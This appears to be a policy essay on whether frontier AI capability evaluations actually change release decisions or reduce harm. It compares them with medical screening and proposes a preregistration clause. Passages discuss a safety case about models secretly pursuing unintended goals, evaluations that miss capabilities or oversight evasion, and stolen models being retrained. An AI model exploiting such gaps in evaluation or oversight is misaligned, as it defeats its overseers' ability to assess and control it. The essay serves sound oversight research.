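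Anthropic had a good argument, because a threshold is too broad if it flags many models with no special ability to help with weapons. But the company interpreted an ambiguous rule in its own favour while assessing a model that might have crossed the threshold. If it had revised the wording before testing Mythos Preview, outsiders could be more confident that the results hadn't influenced the new definition.

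Rule changes can also make a framework stricter. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a lower tier that some models will reach earlier. Its earlier revision, in September 2025, "sharpened" the definitions of its critical levels to focus its strongest measures on the worst threats, which could mean that fewer models reach those levels (Google DeepMind, 2025). OpenAI's planned revision could make its framework stricter or looser, though its August statement emphasised better monitoring, alignment and security.

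### When judgement replaces the tests

Developers have also proceeded on judgement after their models reached the top of their tests. Mythos Preview did so on many of Anthropic's most concrete evaluations, so the company relied more on performance trends and reports from staff who had used the model. Anthropic described the trends as noisy and the staff reports as subjective. It also found oversights late in its evaluation process that could have made it underestimate the model's capabilities. It still concluded that risks from new chemical and biological weapons would remain low, "with substantial uncertainty", even if it released the model to everyone.

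OpenAI's approach to Astra's biological capabilities was easier to check. After consulting 14 outside experts, OpenAI introduced three tests based on unpublished experiments and published an alarm level for each, so readers can see what result would have counted as a warning. One test measures how well a model predicts the effects of changes to a protein. Its alarm level was 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. But OpenAI described the levels as preliminary and expects to change them, so it could still raise an alarm level when a later model approaches it.

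OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival does, and Anthropic's commitments also depend partly on what competitors do, because one developer's restraint may achieve little alone. Even a developer that follows its policy exactly could therefore apply different safeguards to two models with identical scores.

### Why these cases are weak evidence

A handful of cases from two companies can't show how often test results change decisions. The companies also choose which decisions to explain at length. System cards include many scores that led to no action, but a company has much less reason to publish a detailed account of a warning it overruled than of one it acted on.

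OpenAI's accounts of Astra also show how hard it is to identify causes afterwards. On August 18, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing its work. On September 1, it linked the two-week pause specifically to the incident. Both accounts may be honest, since several people probably agreed to the pause for different reasons. But outsiders can't tell from them what OpenAI would have done if only one of the two events had happened.

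The most serious problem is that no company has published what it planned to do before it saw the results. A developer could, hypothetically, record its plans for 20 releases before testing and then compare them with what it did.

| Plan before testing | Released with standard safeguards | Released with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Standard safeguards | 11 | 3 |
| Extra safeguards | 1 | 5 |

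Eight models got extra safeguards, and the developer could truthfully say that it tested each one and then protected it. But it had already planned to protect five of them. Testing added safeguards to three models and removed them from one, so it changed four of the 20 decisions. A collection of success stories would overstate how often testing led to more protection and leave out the model that lost its extra safeguards.

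One case is enough to disprove the claim that test results never matter, and Mythos Preview comes fairly close to being such a case. Medical researchers similarly use case reports to show that something can happen before they measure how often it does.

### A stronger record

A developer could produce much better evidence of whether test results change what it does by writing down its plan before testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The plan would state which safeguards the developer expected to use, when and to whom it expected to release the model, and which results would change the plan. The developer would give a copy to someone outside the company, such as the EU's AI Office, so that nobody could alter the plan later. After the decision, the developer would record what it did and why, even if the results changed nothing.

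Developers test models throughout training, so the people in charge may already have a good idea of the results by the final evaluation, and a plan written just before it will reflect what they know. The developer should write the first version of the plan before training begins and update it after each major round of tests. It should also record every change to its thresholds, along with the results it had already seen when it made the change.

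A plan still can't separate the effect of a test from the effect of another event before the release, such as the July incident. To separate them, the developer could ask two groups of similarly qualified reviewers to recommend safeguards for the same model. Both groups would get the same information about its design, intended users and recent incidents, but only one would see the results of the dangerous capability tests. If the developer assigned reviewers at random and repeated this over many releases, consistent differences between the groups' recommendations would show how much the results influenced the advice. The developer would still use all the evidence, including the test results, in its real decision about each release.

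## Is accuracy evidence treated as if it showed effects on decisions or harm?

Accuracy evidence is sometimes treated as if it showed effects on decisions or harm, though less often than critics suggest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat a low capability score as enough to answer a question about harm. That reasoning can be valid, but only under conditions that their frameworks don't require anyone to check. Laws and company policies rarely claim that testing makes people safer, but none requires evidence that it does.

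### Two arguments

People who complain that developers and regulators read too much into evaluations are usually making one of two arguments. One is that they take capability for harm:

1. An evaluation measures what a model can do in a test.
2. Harm also depends on who uses the model, what they want, what else they need, and which safeguards get in their way.
3. A score therefore supports a conclusion about harm only when combined with evidence about those other factors.
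4. Laws and policies let developers reach conclusions about harm without that evidence.
5. So they treat evidence of capability as evidence of harm.

The other is that they take testing for protection:

1. A test protects people only if its result changes what a developer does and the change reduces harm.
2. A test can be accurate even if neither of these happens.
3. Laws and policies require tests without requiring evidence of changed decisions or reduced harm.
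4. Officials, companies and the public still count testing as protection.
5. So they treat evidence about a test's accuracy as evidence that testing works.

Few people would dispute that harm depends on more than capability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a successful demonstration is little evidence of when a system will attempt a task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment permits the feared consequences. The claim that a score always needs evidence about those other factors is the weak step in the argument about capability, because the lack of a capability can sometimes rule out a harm. The argument about protection depends mainly on whether people actually count testing as protection, which varies between documents.

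| Law or policy | Does it take capability for harm? | Does it take testing for protection? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, it requires testing and risk assessment separately | It leaves open how one should affect the other |
| EU Code of Practice | Partly, because capability tiers can outweigh the required estimate of harm | Partly, because it requires a decision but no evidence that test results influenced it |
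| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, they draw no conclusion from a score | No, though readers of the published reports might |
| White House accord | No | Yes, its signatories expect audits of their controls to give the public confidence in the technology |
| OpenAI | Yes, when scores are low | Partly, because it promises to respond to alarms but doesn't check whether they change decisions |
| Google DeepMind | Yes, when scores are low | Partly, for the same reason as OpenAI |
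| Anthropic | Mostly not, because its Risk Reports discuss capabilities, safeguards and risk separately | Partly, because it explains its decisions but not what it had planned before testing |

None of these documents treats a high score as proof that harm will follow. Developers respond to high scores with safeguards, which is reasonable even if an attack is unlikely. Any mistake lies in treating a low score as proof of safety.

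### Why catching 90% of dangerous models might prevent 36% of the harm

A test can catch a much larger share of dangerous models than the share of harm it prevents. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that 100 dangerous models would each cause the same amount of harm if released with standard safeguards. A test catches 90 of them, and developers add stronger safeguards to 80% of those, or 72 models. The stronger safeguards prevent half the harm each of these models would have caused. Testing then prevents 36% of the total harm (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), even though the test catches 90% of the dangerous models.

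| Scenario | Dangerous models caught | Alarms that lead to stronger safeguards | Harm those safeguards prevent | Total harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% |
| Perfect test | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Developers act on every alarm | 90% | 100% | 50% | 45% |
| Better safeguards | 90% | 80% | 75% | 54% |
| Poor test | 50% | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Developers ignore most alarms | 90% | 30% | 50% | 13.5% |
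| Weak safeguards | 90% | 80% | 10% | 7.2% |

Making this test perfect would prevent only another 4% of the harm, because it already detects most dangerous models. Improving the safeguards would prevent much more. With weak safeguards, even a perfect test that developers always acted on would prevent only 10% of the harm.

The calculation gives a high estimate of the harm that testing prevents because it assumes developers wouldn't have added the safeguards anyway. If they had already planned stronger safeguards for 54 of the 72 models, the test changed only 18 decisions and prevented 9% of the harm. The calculation also assumes that every model is equally dangerous. If one model would cause half the total harm and the test misses it, testing prevents only about 18% of the harm, even though it catches 90 of the 100 models.

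A developer could skip the test and put stronger safeguards on every model, which would prevent 50% of the harm, compared with 36% with the test. The main advantage of testing over this approach is that harmless models can do without the extra safeguards. That would benefit vaccine researchers, but it is a different benefit from catching dangerous models.

Developers haven't published reliable estimates of all three factors for any dangerous capability, so outsiders can't tell whether the real total is closer to 5% or 80%.

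### Finding cancer earlier without saving lives

Ovarian cancer screening is an example of better detection without a clear benefit. Doctors had good reason to expect screening to work, because more than 90% of women survive if the cancer is found at stage I, but only 13% survive for five years if it is found at stage IV.

The UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening (UKCTOCS) tested this idea on 202,562 postmenopausal women. Researchers randomly assigned 50,625 to a yearly blood test, followed by ultrasound if the result looked worrying. They assigned 50,623 to yearly ultrasound and 101,314 to no screening. Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021) report the outcomes after a median of 16.3 years in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up*.

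With the blood test, 47.2% more women had their cancer diagnosed at stage I than with no screening, and 24.5% fewer at stage IV. But 296 women in the blood test group died of the disease (0.58%), compared with 619 in the unscreened group (0.61%), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.58). Ultrasound alone didn't significantly reduce deaths either. The blood test could still have a modest benefit, since the results are compatible with anything from a 17% fall in the death rate to a 10% rise.

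Menon and colleagues think the cancers found earlier were probably too aggressive for the treatments of the time to cure, even at an early stage. They conclude that future screening trials should use deaths from the disease as their main measure.

Screening for neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, failed for a different reason. Canada's programme found more cases but didn't reduce deaths, and many children received treatment they didn't need, according to Cancer Research UK's *How are cancer screening programmes decided in the UK* (2025). Canada, Japan, the USA and Germany withdrew their programmes.

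An AI safeguard such as a filter might not stop the well-funded group that poses most of the danger, or it might mostly stop curious people who would never have attacked anyone. In either case, the developer could truthfully report that its test found a dangerous capability and that its filter blocked thousands of requests.

AI developers have an option that cancer doctors lack, which is to withhold a model and keep it secure. This is almost certain to prevent misuse by anyone outside the company, so evidence that the test is accurate is nearly enough, at least for that model. But developers usually add safeguards and release the model instead, so they also need evidence about the safeguards.

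### When a low score rules out harm

The best defence of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's approach is that a low score really can rule out harm. If a harm requires a certain capability, the probability of the harm can't be higher than the probability that the model has the capability:

P(harm) ≤ P(capability)

If a low score leaves a 1.4% chance that a model can help a novice make a weapon, the chance that the model will contribute to an attack in that way is at most 1.4%.

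A high score alone does not establish how likely harm is. If a developer is 95% sure that its model has the capability, the probability of harm could still be anywhere between almost zero and 95%. The developer needs evidence about attackers and safeguards to narrow that range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that laboratory tests often overestimate how well AI systems work in practice.

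*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could use a model's low score on cyberattack tests to argue that the model won't enable serious harm through cyberattacks. The developer would identify the easiest ways for an attacker to cause such harm with the model, choose tasks that represent them, and show that the model can't give an attacker enough help with those tasks. If a model can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones either. The conclusion is sound only if the capability is necessary for the harm, the test rarely misses the capability, and the model doesn't gain it later.

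It can be hard to establish whether a model needs a particular capability to cause harm. Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers hadn't intended. The company reasoned that a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to do so, and its tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

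*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the claim about stealth. Faulty software has caused large-scale damage without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. The reviewers also found that Google DeepMind's support for the claim was closer to an intuitive analogy with human employees than to evidence.

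These examples are not conclusive. Both were accidents, and a model that meant to cause harm might have to hide its intentions before anyone gave it the same access. Knight Capital's loss was also below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But a deliberate fault can look just like an accidental one, so the CrowdStrike case is a good reason to doubt that a model would need expert stealth. If harm can also happen without the capability, its total probability can be as high as P(capability) plus the probability of harm by other routes, and a better test of stealth doesn't reduce the probability of harm by those other routes.

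Developers can also test the wrong abilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) examined how well a set of common benchmarks covered the capabilities that matter under the EU rules. It found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and none on evading human oversight or automating AI research. Frontier developers run specialised tests as well, but a company that relied on those benchmarks alone would have little evidence for ruling out these capabilities.

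The second condition, that the test rarely misses the capability, depends largely on elicitation. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the examples of a common memory flaw. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts. They conclude that current evaluation methods can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

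That conclusion is too strong if it means that low scores are worthless, because a low score on a sensitive test should still make a developer less worried about the model. Barnett and Thiergart allow a partial exception for misuse. Testers don't have to find everything a model can do if they can find everything an attacker could. They may have an advantage over attackers, since they can use versions of the model without safety training. But attackers who steal the model can train it further. The exception also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, which may use abilities that no tester brought out.

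Finally, a low score is weak evidence about a model that later changes. *Safety Cases* (2024) accounts for this in its standard argument, which requires that the system remain incapable even as it learns or as people modify it after release. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case note that Gemini seemed safe partly because it lacked awareness of its own situation, an ability that developers are actively working to give future models because it makes them more useful. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

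A developer can sometimes infer a low risk of harm from a low score, so critics who say this is always a mistake are wrong. But neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind requires itself to show that all three conditions hold before relying on a low score.

The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous also applies to fewer models each year. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would eventually have to abandon it. OpenAI and Anthropic already rely on safeguards instead to address the risk of models helping novices with weapons, though both can still use low scores to rule out more advanced threats.

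### Does disclosure avoid the problem?

The text of SB 53 and the RAISE Act doesn't equate capability with harm, because neither law bases any conclusion on a score.

Reed and colleagues argue for publishing evaluation results because this lets outsiders examine the methods and gives the public evidence for safety claims, which can increase its trust in AI systems. These reasons support publishing the results more strongly than they support relying on them for safety. Outsiders can learn from even a bad test if the developer describes it fully, but the public should become more trusting only if the results support the claims, and often they haven't.

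Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, criticised OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for not explaining why their results indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, but OpenAI still judged it just short of being able to meaningfully help novices, without saying why. Stein-Perlman also points out that the way a company reports a result can make a huge difference. Google DeepMind, for example, reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after giving the model several attempts.

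Some reports have since improved, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to explain what their scores imply, and *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most regulations and frameworks lack guidance on rigorous reporting. If readers trust a company more because it published a score that doesn't support its claims, they are making a mistake that the law's drafters took care to avoid.

### When an outcome trial is impossible

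Nobody can run the AI equivalent of the ovarian cancer trial for biological attacks. Researchers would have to release some potentially dangerous models without testing them and then wait to see whether more people died. This would be wrong, and catastrophic attacks are so rare that the trial probably wouldn't show whether testing prevents them. Requiring this kind of evidence before developers may use a test would be unreasonable.

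Medical regulators face a similar problem with treatments for possible bioterror threats when exposing people to the threat would be unethical and studies of real exposures aren't feasible. In these cases, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a treatment based on well-controlled animal studies if the results establish that it is "reasonably likely to produce clinical benefit in humans", according to its *Animal Rule Information*. The company must still show that the treatment is safe for people.

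The rule lets a company use a substitute for the missing trial if it justifies the substitute. An AI developer could similarly give novices a harmless laboratory task, compare how well they do with the protected and unprotected versions of its model, and explain why the result should apply to real attacks. The EU Code moves in this direction by asking companies to document how a test differs from real conditions.

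The lack of one kind of trial also doesn't excuse companies from running others. The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence review criteria* state that randomised trials may be unethical or impractical for some high-risk groups, but still call for them wherever feasible. In AI, less serious cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to study their outcomes directly. Without waiting for a catastrophe, a company can also record whether a test changed its plans.

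### Can safety margins and experts fill the gap?

Developers reply that they leave safety margins and ask experts to interpret scores rather than taking them at face value. A margin mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous capability. In the earlier example, a margin that triggers the alarm sooner might raise the share of dangerous models caught from 90% to 99%, which would raise the share of harm prevented from 36% to 39.6%. The margin wouldn't make developers act on more alarms or strengthen the safeguards. Even a margin meant to cover safeguard failures, like the EU Code's, has to be based on evidence of how often safeguards fail.

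Expert judgement can cover every step, including those that nobody can test. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk threshold for their template because linking test scores to a numerical threshold would suggest more precision than developers have. That is a good reason to use judgement, but experts can be wrong about the steps that are hardest to observe.

In the ovarian cancer trial, for example, data after about 11 years suggested that the blood test might have reduced deaths by 15%, though this could have been chance. *Cost-effectiveness of screening for ovarian cancer amongst postmenopausal women* projected the results over the women's lifetimes and called them "promising", at £8,864 for each additional year of healthy life. The model's developers cautioned that the long-term effect on deaths was very uncertain. Five more years of data then showed no significant benefit.

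They had far better data than anyone has on AI-assisted attacks, and they were projecting a trend that had already begun. An expert who estimates how much a filter reduces the risk of a biological attack has no such trend to work from. Developers still have to use expert judgement, but they could ask experts to write down numerical predictions that outsiders can check later, such as how many jailbreaks testers will find in the next six months.

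### What medical regulators require

Regulators also let companies sell medical tests without proof that patients benefit. According to the preamble to the EU's regulation on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood), the benefit of such a test lies in "providing accurate medical information on patients", while the final outcome depends on what other tests and treatments are available. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* suggested simplifying this regulation.

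The FDA asks for more evidence when a wrong test result could do more harm. *Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease* explains that the agency sorts tests into three classes by the risk from an inaccurate result. Most tests in the highest class need approval before companies can sell them, which requires showing that they are safe and effective.

But insurers and screening bodies decide whether to pay for a test or offer it to a whole population, and they often ask for more evidence than is needed for permission to sell it.

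| Who decides | What they decide | Main evidence they ask for | Highest level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA and EU regulators | Whether a company may sell a test | That the test performs well, with closer scrutiny for riskier tests | Usually accuracy |
| MolDx, a programme for molecular tests under Medicare, the US public health insurer | Whether Medicare pays | That the test is valid and changes what doctors do in ways that improve outcomes | Outcome |
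| UK National Screening Committee | Whether to recommend screening a population | Randomised trials showing less death or illness, benefits that outweigh the harms, and value for money | Societal |

MolDx has set this standard since 2011, according to *Establishing Clinical Utility for Diagnostic Tests*. The UK National Screening Committee's requirements come from its *Criteria for a population screening programme*, which also calls for a validated test, an agreed cut-off, and agreed policies on what happens after a positive result.

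So the comparison with medicine only partly supports developers. A regulator can allow a medical test on the basis of accuracy because doctors, insurers and screening bodies will later decide whether it is useful. In frontier AI, there is usually nobody to make that second decision, and no insurer refuses to pay for a test that turns out to be useless.

Medical practice isn't always a good model either. *Rational development and application of biomarkers in the field of autoimmunity* says that manufacturers can often license a laboratory test by showing that it is precise, without showing that it answers a medical question. Rodger, Ramsay and Fergusson (2012), in *Diagnostic randomized controlled trials*, warn that patients and doctors assume diagnostic tests are effective, even though researchers rarely run randomised trials of them. AI regulators who copied these practices would also copy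 a problem that medical researchers have been trying to fix.

Routine AI evaluations most resemble screening, because developers test each new frontier model whether or not anyone suspects it is dangerous. According to the UK National Screening Committee's *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screening* (2026), screening needs stronger evidence than many other kinds of healthcare, partly because most people screened will never develop the disease. False alarms and unnecessary treatment can harm them.

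The analogy with cancer testing is limited because a needless cancer test can lead to surgery on a healthy person, while a needless AI evaluation mostly wastes money and time. Developers therefore shouldn't have to prove that an evaluation saves lives before they run it. But they should need much better evidence before they use its result to release a model without extra safeguards, because a mistake at that point could hurt people.

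The committee also makes an exception for screening whose only purpose is to help people make an informed choice. It doesn't require proof that such screening reduces deaths, but it does require high-quality trials showing that the test accurately measures risk. SB 53, a disclosure law, also aims mainly to inform people. By the committee's standard, California wouldn't have to show that publishing results prevents attacks, but developers would have to show that the published tests were accurate.

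### Is testing without consequences worse than no testing?

Some critics think evaluations can do harm even when they are accurate. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluations only make sense if laws force companies to act on the results, and that no such laws exist. It also argues that testing shifts the burden of proof, so that outsiders have to prove a particular model is dangerous rather than companies having to prove their work is safe. It adds that these outsiders depend on the companies for access to the model.

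Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's 2024 o1 model, argues more moderately that people get more used to ignoring alarming results each time a company publishes one and releases the model anyway. Opponents of regulation could later point out that testers had worried about o1 and nothing terrible had happened. This argument could persuade people even though one harmless release is little evidence that the next model will be safe. Leicht wants evaluations to end in clear recommendations, ranging from no release to release without limits.

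In the comments below the ControlAI adviser's essay, one defender wrote that evaluators had helped get laws such as the EU AI Act and SB 53 passed, and that any future law with real force would need people who already know how to test models. The same commenter compared AI with medicines, noting that in 1962, after a public outcry over a disaster and decades of weaker rules, the FDA gained the power to demand proof that drugs work. Another defender argued that with testing organisations already in place, lawmakers would only have to require cooperation with them.

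The critics are right that a test result protects people only if someone acts on it. But the claim that no rules require action is too strong, because signatories of the EU Code have promised not to proceed if they judge a model's risks unacceptable. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview after worrying test results, although no law required it to. The criticism about the burden of proof applies quite well to OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules for low scores, but less well to the EU Code, under which the company has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable.

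The medical history is encouraging for defenders, but it also shows that a weak system can last a long time. US drug law didn't require proof that drugs worked until lawmakers added that requirement, and better testing alone would not have created it.

Evaluators are sometimes more careful than the people who use their results. The essay quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying its goal is "not to designate any system as 'safe'". The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case couldn't tell whether the company had used the case to decide on Gemini's release or had only written it as research. Readers could easily have assumed that such a careful argument had influenced the decision.

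### A clause that asks for evidence about decisions

Lawmakers could make it a legal duty to write down a plan before testing, and they wouldn't have to wait for better tests. Medical researchers already have a useful model. As *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* explains, randomised trials of diagnostic tests follow a strategy for managing patients that the researchers define before they know the results. For frontier AI, a clause might read:

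> Before a developer first evaluates a new frontier model for a dangerous capability, it shall give the supervising authority a dated plan that states (a) how it will release the model, and with which safeguards, if the evaluations give no reason to change course; (b) which results would lead it to change that plan, and what it would do instead; and (c) how often each evaluation is likely to miss the capability, with supporting evidence, or that it has no reliable estimate. The developer may depart from its plan if it records the reason before release. Within 30 days of release, the developer shall publish the plan, the results, its decision and any departure from the plan. It may withhold details that would help an attacker, but shall give them to the authority. Each year, the authority shall publish how many decisions followed the original plan, how many changed because of evaluation results,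 and how many changed for other reasons.

Part 1(b) matters most because it sets the response before anyone knows whether it will be expensive. It would also address Stein-Perlman's complaint that companies don't say which results would change their minds. Part 1(c) lets a developer admit that it doesn't know its test's error rate, which is better than forcing it to invent one.

Fixing the response in advance can give developers a reason not to report bad results. GovAI describes how Anthropic's old policy gave the company a perverse incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The model clause could create the same incentive. Allowing departures from the plan weakens that incentive, since a developer can report a bad result and then argue for a different response. The authority could also have independent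 evaluators decide whether a result meets the conditions in part 1(b).

Developers could also manipulate the count of changed decisions. A company that intended to use strong filters could write a plan with weak ones, then claim that it strengthened them because of its test results. To discourage this, the authority could compare each plan with the safeguards on the company's previous model and ask for an explanation if the new plan is weaker. If the test results are good, it could also require the company to follow its plan or explain why it used stronger filters.
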